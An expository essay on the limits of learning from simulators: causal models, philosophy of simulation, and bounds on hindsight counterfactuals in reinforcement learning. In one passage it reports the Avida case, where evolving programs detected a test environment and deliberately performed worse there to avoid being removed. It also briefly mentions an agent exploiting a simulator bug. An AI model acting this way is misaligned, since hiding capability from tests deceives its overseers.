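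An agent can train on the missing cases in a simulator. Engineers can raise simulated patients' blood pressure directly and let the agent try both treatments on them. But they have to choose which variables to change, and an agent that copes well with those changes may not cope with others. Richens and Everitt expect that competence across a smaller range of changes would still require some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't determine how much.

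Unlike a typical trial-and-error learner, the agent in the theorem must also do well after the change without practising first. If the medical system could try both treatments on a few hundred patients taking the second drug, it would soon find the better one, even if it didn't have the right causal model beforehand. For such a learner, good eventual performance in many environments may show only that it learns quickly.

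The theorems are therefore more useful for identifying what training can't achieve. If an agent's experience doesn't determine a causal relation that affects the best decision, no algorithm can guarantee low regret from that experience alone, however large the network is or however long it trains. This supports Pearl's claim that predicting the effects of untried interventions requires more than trying other actions.

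### Whether the recoverable model is the agent's knowledge

We could replace the driving agent with a program that uses a long table listing "fast" or "slow" for every change we might announce. If the entries are correct, we can use the table to calculate that frost raises the chance of ice from 30 to 90 percent. But the program only looks up entries, so it never calculates a probability of ice and could not report one.

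Richens and Everitt call a policy of this kind "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can answer the same causal questions. They go further and conclude that robust control requires "understanding", which they define as having learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues are more cautious in the 2025 paper. They say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

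Bellot and colleagues avoid the question by following the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs as descriptions that help us predict behaviour. On this view, we can say that a bear hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce, without supposing that the bear has any such thought. The lookup table would have beliefs about frost in the same sense.

One might object that this makes it too easy to have a model, since almost any behaviour can be interpreted as pursuing some goal under some set of beliefs. Older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues reply that one could fit a world model even to an agent that acts at random. Their own method recovers the environment's actual probabilities, which a random agent's choices would not reveal. The recovered model is therefore evidence that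 the agent got something right about its environment, and not just a convenient way to describe the agent's behaviour.

The agent may not be able to use this information for anything else. Someone who extracted the causal model from the table could work out the best speed for a new reward, such as one that also counted fuel, but the table itself has no entries for that reward. To adapt, the agent would need a way to extract the model itself, or an internal model that it already used to make decisions. A table for a realistic environment would be impossibly large, so it's plausible that a compact network that performed equally well would compute something more like a causal model. The theorems don't prove this, and finding out requires testing actual networks.

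An agent can also know more than its behaviour shows. It might predict the effects of its actions accurately but make mistakes when planning a long sequence of them. It would then fail the theorem's test of competence, and the method might not recover the agent's model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that examining the network's internal activity could reveal knowledge that such an agent's choices do not.

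## The view that a simulation shows only what was built into it

The medical system that had never treated patients on the second drug could practise on simulated patients, but programmers would first have to specify how patients with improved blood pressure respond to each treatment. If the programmers believe model A, the system learns to prescribe treatment 1, and if they believe model B, it learns to prescribe treatment 0. Either way, the system correctly learns the effects of its actions in the simulator, but its trials cannot show which model is true of real patients.

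Philosophers of science have long argued about whether simulations in general can show only what was built into them. Beisbart (2012) asks how scientists can learn about a real system by running a program, without observing the system. These arguments are about scientists who run simulations, so they need some adaptation to apply to learning agents.

### Working out what the assumptions imply

The sceptical slogan is that "a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it". The wording comes from *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon 1996), by Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. Simon presents the slogan as something people often say and agrees with it, but he denies that simulations therefore tell us nothing new.

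His main reason is that people don't know everything that follows from what they know. Meteorologists have the equations that govern the air, but they need a computer to work out what a vast number of interacting variables will do. Engineers often understand every component of a design and still can't predict how the whole will behave. Similarly, the rules of Go are short and determine which moves are best in every position, but knowing them does not make anyone a strong player. An agent that plays millions of games finds out what the rules imply.

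Simon thinks simulation can help even with systems we understand poorly, because we usually care about only a few of their properties. Scientists knew a great deal about how matter behaves before they knew about molecules. Similarly, the programmers of a driving simulator can ignore the chemistry of rubber if they know how well tyres grip each surface.

Some simulations add very little. After the Second World War, the economist A. W. Phillips built the Moniac, a hydraulic machine that simulated a Keynesian economy. Simon thought it was useful for teaching but revealed nothing that people couldn't easily get from simple equations. A simulation is most informative when the consequences of its assumptions are hard to work out any other way.

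### Whether the material matters

Simon's reply leaves open whether simulations are as good as experiments at justifying beliefs about the world. Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan, who both write about method in economics, argue that experiments are better because they use the same kind of stuff as the thing under investigation. Volunteers who trade in a laboratory market are people, like traders outside it, whereas simulated traders resemble real ones only in an abstract, formal way.

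The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a counterexample. Engineers simulate new silicon devices on computers whose processors are also made of silicon, but running the simulation is still not an experiment on the device. The philosopher Wendy Parker replies to Guala and Morgan that the two systems must be similar in the respects that matter for the question, whatever they are made of. A computer simulation based on the best models of celestial mechanics will represent the planets' orbits better than any experiment.

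Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, rejects any general ranking of experiments and simulations. Her main example is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, in which twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one cell, evolved in separate flasks. After 10,000 generations, mutation rates in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. The researchers suggested that the same mechanism could operate in wild *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, and the laboratory bacteria's close relationship to these wild bacteria clearly helps that inference.

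They also noticed that cells in one population stayed the same size for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter over the next 100, and then stopped growing for another 300. They proposed that a similar process might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. This inference depends on whether the fossil species evolved under similar conditions, such as a constant environment in which beneficial mutations were rare. Unlike the other inference from the same flasks, it does not rely on shared material, so the fossil species need not be anything like bacteria.

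Parke accepts that a physical sample is often the best place to start when we know little about something. But chemists understand bonds well enough to calculate how replacing an atom changes the angles in a familiar molecule. An experiment would cost far more and not give them a better answer.

### Simulations as models of experiments

Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, argues that simulations are not experiments, contrary to some philosophers who defend simulations on the grounds that they are. In his account, experimenting on a system requires intervening on it and observing it, with the overriding aim of learning how it reacts. A cosmologist who changes the starting conditions of a simulated universe does not touch or observe any real galaxies. The cosmologist is not normally experimenting on the computer either. A network may assign the job to a machine that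 the cosmologist could not identify, and the cosmologist learns nothing about its processor from the printed results.

Beisbart's most important argument is that the assumptions needed to set up a simulation already imply its results, which is not true of an experiment. In the 1880s, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, a medium that many physicists then believed in. The design of their apparatus did not determine whether they would find any motion. Someone who simulated the experiment would have to assume, at least implicitly, that the earth moves through the ether or that it doesn't, and the result would follow from that assumption.

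Running a simulation therefore cannot refute the assumptions built into it. If its output conflicts with what astronomers see, their observations are the evidence against those assumptions. Adding random numbers makes little difference, because scientists usually want results that don't depend on the particular numbers drawn, and these results still follow from the assumptions.

Beisbart also imagines a mathematical genius who can do all of a simulation's calculations in milliseconds. Her answers would be as useful as the computer's, but nobody would call her arithmetic an experiment. He concludes that many simulations model possible experiments. Choosing the starting conditions represents an intervention, and reading the output represents an observation.

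Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of simulation, doubts that experiments are in principle more powerful than simulations, but thinks that they come first, because building a simulation takes sophisticated knowledge that people usually get from a long history of experiments and observations. Massimi and Bhimji (2015), in *Computer simulations and experiments*, agree that experiments come first but deny that this makes simulations inferior. In the search for the Higgs boson, physicists used simulations as part of the experiment, to help determine what their detectors should record from known processes so that they could recognise a new particle. However, the physicists also had data from real collisions, which an agent trained only in a simulator does not have.

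### Roush's other-things-equal argument

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush defends the view that experiments are superior to simulations, but thinks the dispute has relied on unfair comparisons. An expert's simulation of a familiar system may well be more reliable than a beginner's experiment on a poorly understood one, but we learn little about the two methods from that. Roush therefore compares them on one definite question about the actual world. The experimenter and the simulator start with the same background knowledge and equal skill, and each has whatever equipment or computing power the work requires. The experiment need not be affordable or ethical, because the comparison concerns what it would show if someone did it.

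Her main example is a series of experiments from around 1909, in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil and recorded where they went. Physicists knew that alpha particles were helium atoms without their electrons. They also knew that atoms contained negative electrons but were neutral overall, so atoms had to contain positive charge too, but they did not know where it was. In the leading model, by J. J. Thomson, it was spread evenly throughout the atom.

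Geiger and Marsden did not have to assume where the charge in a gold atom was. The charge in the real atoms deflected the particles, and some came almost straight back. Ernest Rutherford explained this in 1911 by proposing that atoms have a small, dense nucleus.

A programmer in 1909 with the same knowledge and an unlimited computer could give the simulated particles the right mass and charge, and include the law by which charges attract and repel each other. But to simulate what happens when a particle reaches an atom, the programmer would also have to specify where the atom's positive charge is. The output would show how particles scatter from Thomson's atoms if the programmer spread the charge out, and from Rutherford's if the programmer put it in the centre.

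Running both versions, or a thousand others, would not show how gold actually scatters alpha particles. It would only calculate the consequences of the hypotheses, as Thomson and Rutherford did on paper. To get the actual scattering from a simulation, the programmer would need to know something about the atom that the experimenters did not need to know. Roush concludes that simulation is always inferior to experiment on questions like this.

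The argument applies under two conditions. First, the answer must depend on an unknown feature of the world, and the experimenter must be able to interpret the result without knowing that feature. Second, the sample must belong to a kind whose members share the feature. Gold is an ideal case because its atoms have the same internal properties, including any undiscovered ones, apart from differences between isotopes. The category "human being" is often too broad because researchers can't assume that everyone's liver will respond to a drug in the same way, so they may have to study a narrower group.

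Roush agrees with the critics of Guala and Morgan that shared material is not what matters. A rubber ball and a rubber tyre behave very differently. But a road test of one tyre is a good guide to other tyres of the same model, even if the manufacturer keeps the rubber's composition secret. To simulate the tyre, someone would have to specify how it behaves on the road.

A simulation can be just as good as an experiment if no unknown feature affects the answer, so Parker's example of the planets doesn't refute Roush. It is harder to tell how much we know about other systems. Scientists know a lot about the atoms in a protein, for example, but are less certain of the combined forces that make a long chain of them fold. They model those forces to find the intermediate steps of folding because they can't watch every step in a real protein, and they compare their simulations with the features of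 folding that they can measure.

Roush's argument explains why each side could find convincing examples, and it is more useful than a general ranking. To judge a simulator, we should ask whether the answer we want depends on anything its programmers did not know. This can be hard to tell, because they may not know what they left out.

### An agent's trials as experiments on a program

Unlike most scientists who run simulations, a learning agent has no access to the assumptions in the code. But when a driving agent brakes, it intervenes on a real process, because it changes the state of a running program and then receives the next state. Schulte and Poupart's argument therefore applies, and an agent with complete records can learn the effects of its actions on the program without confounding.

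It is less clear whether these trials count as experiments in Beisbart's sense. In his example, a potter who handles and watches the clay is not experimenting if she uses what she learns only to shape the pot, but she is if she wants to find out about a new sort of clay. An agent that explores only to earn reward is like the potter who just wants to shape the pot, which is close to Yiu and colleagues' complaint about reinforcement learning. An agent with an internal reward for information is more like the potter investigating a new clay. But the potter learns something about clay in both cases, so the agent's motive doesn't determine whether it gains knowledge.

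Beisbart's point about built-in results also needs adjusting. The code, the random seed and the agent's actions determine what happens, but the agent doesn't know the code or the seed, so its predictions can be wrong and a trial can correct them. If it predicts that the car will stop in 30 metres and the car takes 50, it has learned something about the program. The trial cannot correct the programmers' assumptions about real roads, because those assumptions are the reason the car took 50 metres.

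### When the program is the subject matter

Peschard (2010), in *Is Simulation an Epistemic Substitute for Experimentation?*, distinguishes between what researchers manipulate, what their results are about, and the wider interest that motivates the work. When researchers test a drug on rats, they manipulate rats and their results are about rats, although they hope to learn about humans. Peschard thinks that in many experiments, especially in physics, researchers manipulate the same system they are studying. In a simulation, they manipulate a model to study something else.

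Some learning agents, however, need to understand a program itself. An agent that learns to play a video game or use a piece of software by practising with it is experimenting directly on that program. If the program has a bug that nobody has noticed, the agent can discover it, just as the alpha particle experiments revealed a nucleus that nobody knew about. Roush's second condition also holds, since two copies of the same version of a program are even more alike than two tyres of the same model.

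Go is almost as clear a case. The game consists of its rules, so a program that implements them correctly leaves nothing out if we only want to know about the game itself. But the rules don't determine how people play, so an agent that has only played against itself might know the game extremely well without knowing anything about the habits of human opponents. And if the programmers made a mistake in the scoring rule, the agent would master a slightly different game.

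Simulators for robots and medical systems usually represent something outside the program, such as a floor or a patient. Suppose the programmers of a clinic simulator assume that the recovery rates in the records from the earlier example show the treatments' effects. They make a quarter of the simulated patients recover on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0. An agent that assigns treatments by coin toss will find treatment 1 better, although treatment 0 is better in the real clinic. More trials will only make the agent's estimate more precise. The coin tosses prevented confounding in the agent's own data, but the programmers had already built the effects of confounding in the records into the simulator.

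A single simulator can combine exact components with approximate ones. Engineers might run a car's actual braking software in a simulated world with approximate tyres and pedestrians. The agent's trials could reveal an unknown fault in the software, but not an unknown property of real tyres. How much the approximations matter depends on the task, and engineers can measure this by testing the trained agent on the real system.

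### What the programmers knew and what they did not

An agent can, in a sense, learn what its programmers already knew. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, argues that the results of a simulation are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence about the world exists. A person who doesn't have that other evidence may gain new knowledge from the simulation. Suppose engineers have measured how tyres grip wet roads and put the measurements into a driving simulator. An agent that skids in the simulator learns from their road tests, much as a student learns from a textbook.

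Philosophers disagree about when people may trust a simulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart thinks it is reasonable to trust simulations as we trust our senses and other people's testimony, on the assumption that everything is working properly. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that such trust is appropriate only if we have no reason to doubt the source, and that complex simulations often give us reasons for doubt. In later work, described in the 2026 revision of the encyclopedia entry, Alvarado treats simulations as scientific instruments, which need refinement and calibration before anyone can rely on them.

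An agent that receives only simulated states and rewards cannot calibrate its simulator, because it has no real data to compare with the simulator's output. Engineers can compare simulated stopping distances with real ones. If the simulator is accurate, the agent may make correct predictions about real roads, but only the engineers have reasons to trust those predictions.

Agents can also discover things that their programmers did not know. Parke describes a case from Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs compete and evolve. The researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a test environment, measured its performance and killed any mutant that had improved. The population still adapted. The programs had evolved to detect the test environment and perform worse there, so they were not killed. Avida is an evolutionary system, not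 a reinforcement learning agent, but the case shows how trial and error can exploit a consequence of the rules that the programmers had missed.

A discovery of this kind may not be true outside the simulator. A driving agent might find a better way to brake before a bend, one that follows from correct laws of motion the programmers had never applied to that situation. It might also find that the car speeds up when it scrapes a wall at a certain angle, because of an error in the collision code. Both discoveries would be new to the programmers, and the agent's trials would support them equally well, so the agent could not tell from those trials that only the first was true of real cars.

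Morgan argues that simulations can surprise researchers, but that only experiments can confound them, by producing behaviour they can't explain with the theory they started from. Parke replies that simulations can also reveal hidden mechanisms. In the Sugarscape model, for instance, agents that follow a few simple rules for finding and consuming sugar produce migrations and unequal distributions of wealth. But Parke concedes that physical systems are arguably much better for discovering unknown mechanisms at the level of individual molecules.

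One of Parke's examples of such a discovery comes from Barbara McClintock, who was studying what caused colour patterns in maize when she found that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Other geneticists believed that the positions of genes were fixed. If they had written a maize simulator, they would presumably have built in that assumption. An agent that bred the simulated plants for reward could then have discovered many unforeseen consequences of the assumption, but not that the genes of real maize move.

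## Whether trials can say what another action would have done on the same occasion

An agent that has tried every action as often as it likes in a perfect simulator knows how often each action succeeds in each state. It may still be unable to tell whether a different action would have succeeded on a particular past occasion, given what actually happened. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent can answer what-if queries through online learning, but that it needs a causal model for hindsight counterfactuals like this one, even when it does all the exploring itself.

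### Two worlds with identical trials

On each occasion, a hidden fair coin u comes up 0 or 1, and the agent chooses an action a, also 0 or 1. In one world the reward is u, as in a lottery where your choice of ticket counter doesn't affect whether you win. In the other world the reward is u XOR a, which is 1 if u and a differ and 0 if they are the same. This is like a game where the agent has to guess which of two boxes holds a prize.

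| | Lottery, a = 0 | Lottery, a = 1 | Boxes, a = 0 | Boxes, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin shows 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin shows 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every action wins half of the time in both worlds. Cleverer exploration doesn't help, because the coin is flipped again on each occasion. An agent that alternates its actions, or switches after every loss, will see a random sequence of wins and losses with the same probabilities in either world, so even after a million trials it would be as unsure which world it is in as it was at the start.

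Suppose that the agent chose a = 0 and received 1. In both worlds, the coin must have shown 1. Had the agent chosen a = 1, it would have received 1 in the lottery and 0 in the box game. Without using the observed outcome, the what-if query has the same answer in both worlds, since the chance that a = 1 gives a reward of 1 is one half in each.

Finding out what another action would have done on the same occasion requires resetting the simulator to the moment before the choice and reusing the saved random seed. Without the seed, the program tosses the coin again, and a = 1 is rewarded half of the time, as before. An agent in ordinary training has no access to the seed.

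### Inferring the noise, changing the action, predicting

If we have a full structural causal model, we can compute a hindsight counterfactual in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. We first use what happened to update our beliefs about the background noise. We then replace the equation for the action with the alternative action, and run the altered model with the updated beliefs to predict the outcome.

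Schulte and Poupart apply this to their hockey player. A healthy player close to the net passes, and a moment later the team scores. In their model nobody can score against a healthy goalie, so the probability that the goalie is unfit rises from 1/2 to 1. If we change the pass to a shot and keep the goalie unfit, the shot is certain to score. Without knowing that the team later scored, we would have put the shot's chance at 1/2.

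The clinic example shows what the procedure needs. Suppose a coin toss assigns a patient to treatment 1 and the patient does not recover. Treatment 1 cures the youngest 20 percent, so this patient's age U is between 0.2 and 1. Treatment 0 cures everyone below 0.4, which covers 0.2 of that 0.8 range, so the chance that this patient would have recovered on it is 25 percent.

But in another disease, treatment 1 could cure the oldest fifth of patients instead of the youngest. The recovery rates would still be 40 and 20 percent, so a randomised trial that didn't record age would give the same results. Patients who failed to recover on treatment 1 would now be those with an age below 0.8, and treatment 0 would have cured 50 percent of them.

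A trial gives the recovery rate for each treatment separately. To infer the noise, we also need to know which patients the treatment cures, and to predict the alternative outcome, we need to know what the other treatment does for those same patients. No patient in the trial takes both treatments on the same occasion, so the data don't show how a patient's outcome under one treatment is related to their outcome under the other. We have to get that relation from the equations or by observing the hidden factor, which here is age.

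### Why the layers stay separate

The two worlds are an example of a general pattern. Bareinboim and colleagues describe Pearl's three layers as qualitatively different kinds of knowledge, and a 2020 theorem by Elias Bareinboim and other co-authors makes this precise. For almost all structural causal models, knowing every answer on one layer still leaves some questions on the next layer open. "Almost all" here means that a model drawn at random from a continuous range of models would have zero probability of being an exception.

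A larger network or a longer training run does not let the agent learn what another action would have done on the same occasion. The usual kind of world model doesn't either, because even a perfect one gives only the probability of each next state under each action, and those probabilities are the same in the lottery and the box game.

Some hindsight questions are still answerable under the theorem. If an action always succeeds, we know it would have succeeded on an occasion when the agent did something else. Many questions fall between this easy case and the two worlds, and we can answer them in part from trials.

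### What success rates do settle

Suppose action A succeeds 70 percent of the time and action B succeeds 40 percent of the time. The agent took B and succeeded. Would A have succeeded too?

On any occasion there are four possibilities: both actions would succeed, only A would, only B would, or neither would. Trials fix the total for A at 70 occasions in 100 and the total for B at 40, but they don't fix how much the two groups overlap. Here are three ways to fill in the numbers:

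| Occasions out of 100 | Smallest overlap | Unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would succeed | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| Only A would succeed | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Only B would succeed | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Neither would succeed | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Chance that A would have succeeded, given that B did | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 |

The overlap is at least 10. A fails on only 30 occasions, so even if all of these are among B's 40 successes, A would also have worked on the other 10. The overlap is at most 40, because B succeeds only 40 times. The share of B's successes on which A would also have worked is therefore between 10/40 and 40/40, or 0.25 and 1, and every value in that range is compatible with the trials.

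More generally, let p be the success rate of the alternative action and q that of the action taken. Then

max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) ≤ P(the alternative would have succeeded, given success) ≤ min(1, p/q)

When p and q are both one half, the range runs from 0 to 1, with the box game at 0 and the lottery at 1.

Such bounds can be informative enough for practical purposes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that medical malpractice cases depend on whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the breach in care. An accident investigator might ask a similar question about a car that held its speed and crashed. Suppose that in such situations holding speed leads to a collision 50 percent of the time and hard braking does so 10 percent of the time. In 100 such situations, holding speed would lead to 50 collisions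 and braking to 10, so braking would prevent at least 40 of the 50. The probability that braking would have prevented this collision is therefore at least 80 percent. If the investigator only has to decide whether braking would more likely than not have prevented it, trials are sufficient.

The noise on one occasion amounts to a complete list of where every action in every state would have led. With S states and A actions there are S^(S × A) such lists, so ten states and four actions give 10^40. Earlier methods calculated bounds by searching over the probabilities of all these lists, which is impractical with many states and actions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the search always reduces to short formulas when the state is fully observed and there are no confounders. In the simplest case, where the two actions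 can't lead to any of the same states, the formulas are the bounds just given.

### Choosing a mechanism

To get a single answer instead of a range, many researchers add an assumption. For a binary choice with a binary outcome, they usually assume monotonicity, meaning that the action with the higher success rate never fails on an occasion when the other would succeed. The overlap is then the largest in the table, so A would certainly have succeeded. Monotonicity is sometimes plausible, for instance if a drug helps some patients and harms none, but trials of the two actions can't confirm it.

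It is less obvious what to assume when there are more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states. Under the action taken, states 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and under the alternative they have probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The system went to state 2. Suppose a program picks the next state by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and dividing that interval among the states in numerical order. A draw between 0.25 and 0.5 gives state 2 under the action taken and state 3 under the alternative. If the programmer had listed state 4 before state 3, the same draw would have given state 4 under the alternative.

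The order in which a programmer lists the outcomes in a simulator's code has no effect on any trial, but it determines what another action would have done on the same occasion. Rerunning the simulator with a saved seed and a different action correctly shows what would have happened in that program. If the programmer chose the order arbitrarily, though, the rerun doesn't show what would have happened in the real system.

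Oberst and Sontag find the answer "state 3" unreasonable, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. They propose a condition, counterfactual stability, to exclude such answers. Under this condition, the outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. With two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity.

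They then describe a mechanism that satisfies the condition, the Gumbel-max model. For each possible outcome j, draw a number u_j evenly between 0 and 1 and compute g_j = −log(−log u_j), which follows a standard Gumbel distribution. The outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j

where p_j is its probability under the chosen action. This reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. To answer a hindsight question, we can draw the g's many times, keep only the draws that give the outcome we observed, and find the winner again with the alternative action's probabilities. In the four-state example, the system would have stayed with state 2 about 77 percent of the time and gone to state 4 the other 23 percent. It would never have gone to state 3.

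Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that the Gumbel-max model is an assumption. It gives the same distribution of trial results as any other mechanism with the same probabilities, so trial data cannot show that it is the right one. Whether it is reasonable depends on the case. In the box game, both actions have the same probability of winning, so the model implies that the other action would have had the same outcome. An agent using the model that found the prize in one box would wrongly conclude that it would have found the prize in the other box too.

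People who accept counterfactual stability can still disagree about counterfactual probabilities. In a small example from Lally and colleagues, the trial data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that, on the same occasion, another action would have led to a particular state. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65, while the ordinary probability of that state under the other action, ignoring what happened on that occasion, is 0.6. Lally and colleagues think 0.65 is too high, because the state could have followed the action actually taken but didn't, and this should not make it more likely under the alternative. They therefore add an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity, which brings the answer back to exactly 0.6.

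An assumed mechanism can still be useful for finding mistakes. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was much worse. Oberst and Sontag then used the Gumbel-max model to estimate how each patient would have fared under the new policy. About 10 percent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model's prediction for this patient was wrong, but it drew attention to a record in which a doctor could see the policy's fault.

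### Bounds on whole sequences of actions

Hindsight questions about an agent usually concern a whole sequence of actions, and engineers usually have to estimate the probabilities from limited data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) address both problems in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They call the lack of data statistical uncertainty and the lack of a known mechanism causal uncertainty. Their method puts an interval around each estimated probability, then computes hindsight bounds that hold for all probabilities within these intervals and all mechanisms that satisfy the method's assumptions.

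They tested the bounds in GridWorld, a simple navigation task with a goal and a fire. They recorded 100 runs of a mediocre policy and asked how much reward a better policy would have earned on those same occasions. The better policy's ordinary expected reward is 333. The averages of their bounds were:

| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
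| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More trials can narrow the range only to the 138 points in the last row. That gap remains because the mechanism is unknown.

The true value lies within the bounds in every row because hindsight answers have to average out to the ordinary one. In the earlier example, the probability that A would have succeeded when B succeeded was between 0.25 and 1. If it was 0.25, A must have been certain to succeed whenever B failed, since 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7. If it was 1, A's probability of success when B failed must have been 0.5, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Both cases give the same average, so a correct average is no evidence that a method is right about individual occasions. The Gumbel-max model in the 2025 paper also passed a test of this kind.

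Lally and colleagues also looked for policies that would have done well under the least favourable mechanism. In Frozen Lake, another navigation task, their policies had an average worst-case value of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The figures were 283 and 227 in GridWorld, and −24.6 and −78.3 in an aircraft control task. Their method has an advantage in this comparison because it is designed to maximise the worst case. In the 2025 paper, a Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average, for example in the replanned treatment of a simulated sepsis patient who had died.

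The method can also find the smallest change that would have improved the outcome. In one GridWorld run that ended in the fire, changing one action would usually have kept the agent out of it but would never have got the agent to the goal. Changing two actions would have got it there more than 60 percent of the time. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many actions needed to change.

The bounds are "robust" only across mechanisms that satisfy counterfactual stability and monotonicity, and the box game violates both. For that game, the formulas would give a probability of exactly 1 that the other box also held the prize. Lally and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that users can drop the assumptions where they don't fit. In the tasks they tested, doing so made little difference to the average width of the bounds, which rose from 0.55 to 0.65 in the more random version of GridWorld.

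### Where the gap closes

If the agent can see the coin before it acts, a few trials of each action are enough to tell the two worlds apart. When the coin shows 1, both actions win in the lottery, but only a = 0 wins in the box game. Once the agent knows which world it is in, it can answer any hindsight question, because it knows what the coin showed and what each action does in that case.

Trials can also show this in any deterministic environment whose full state the agent knows. The state and the action together determine what happens next, so an action has the same outcome every time the agent takes it from that state. Trying the other action from the same state therefore shows what it would have done on the earlier occasion.

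In Go, the standard example, a player who lost can set up the position before the sixtieth move and play a different move, and the rules determine what the board will look like. Whether that move would have won the game also depends on the opponent. If the opponent is a program that always replies to a position in the same way, the player can find out by replaying the rest of the game. If the opponent is a person, or a program that chooses partly at random, a replay shows only what might have happened, because the opponent may reply differently each time. The rules alone determine whether the move would have won against perfect play, though computing the answer may be impossible in practice.

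*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) extends this approach to cases where part of the situation is hidden. The agent infers the hidden scenario from what happened, then runs other actions through deterministic transition functions. All the randomness is in the scenario, so if the evidence leaves only one possible scenario, the agent can work out exactly what another action would have done.

When an environment is nearly deterministic, trials leave only a narrow range for the probability that another action would have succeeded on the same occasion. If A succeeds 95 percent of the time and B succeeds 90 percent of the time, both would succeed on at least 85 percent of occasions. A would therefore have succeeded on at least 0.85/0.9, or about 94 percent, of the occasions when B did. Lally and colleagues found the same pattern in GridWorld, where their bounds on individual transitions were 0.08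 wide on average when moves were reliable and 0.55 wide when moves were much more random.

### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

Some statisticians would say the two worlds show that the question is flawed. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objected that nobody can observe what would have happened under another action, or test the assumptions made about such outcomes, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. His objection applies to both the box game and the lottery.

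Dawid distinguished between predicting the effects of an action and identifying the cause of something that has already happened. Prediction does not require counterfactuals, because decision theory uses only the probability of each outcome under each action. Counterfactuals are relevant to the causes of past events, but the answer may remain ambiguous even with unlimited data unless we have an essentially deterministic theory.

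Pearl replied in a published comment, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), which he summarised in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*. He agreed that science should ask questions that data can test, but distinguished dogmatic empiricists, who demand that every step of an argument refer to something observable, from pragmatic ones, who require only that the final conclusion be testable and allow any tools that help to reach it. Pearl points out that a strict dogmatist would have to avoid dividing by negative numbers, because nobody can cut an object into a negative number of equal parts. On the pragmatic view, statements about how an individual patient would have responded are acceptable if they lead to correct predictions about groups of patients.

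This is a good defence of counterfactuals as a tool, but it doesn't help someone whose final question is about a single occasion. If we ask whether a = 1 would have produced a reward just now, the conclusion itself is untestable, and a pragmatic empiricist has as much reason as Dawid to be suspicious of it. The disagreement is narrower than it first looks. In *Causation and decision* (2022), Pearl judged Dawid's later decision-theoretic framework to be compatible in many respects with causal graphs.

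Some claims about what another action would have done can be tested later, because the hidden factor that affected the outcome persists. Suppose that a car skidded when its driver braked hard, and an investigator claims that gentle braking would have stopped it safely because one tyre was badly worn. If the tyre is still on the car, engineers can return to the same stretch of road and brake gently. The tyre's wear is then part of the state, even though nobody had recorded it. An agent can also sometimes recover hidden information by recording which action it intended before exploration changed it. But if the hidden factor is random and drawn afresh on every occasion, like a coin toss, nothing remains to examine afterwards.

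An agent whose only goal is reward does not need to know which of the two worlds it is in, because it earns half a point per turn on average in both, whatever it does. An investigator deciding whether the agent's choice was to blame for a loss does need to know, because the other action would have won in the box game but not in the lottery.

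## How learning algorithms obtain and use counterfactual outcomes

An agent that only seeks reward doesn't need hindsight counterfactuals, but it may learn faster with them. After a bad drive, it helps to know whether a different action would have made the same drive go better, because the traffic, not the action, may have caused the bad result. Trials alone can't establish this, so researchers have had to find other ways to give agents this information.

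### Replaying a simulator with the same seed

The most direct way to obtain a counterfactual outcome is to rerun a simulator from a saved state with the same random seed but a different action. If a simulated car braked gently and hit a pedestrian, the program can repeat the scene with hard braking. The two runs give the true outcomes of both actions in that simulator.

A program can copy a simulator's state exactly because that state is a finite list of numbers in memory. Nobody can rerun a situation that exactly on a real road. If the first run didn't wreck the car, engineers can return it to the same spot at the same speed, but they can't restore the tyres' temperature, the wind or what the pedestrian was thinking, and they have no complete list of what they would need to restore.

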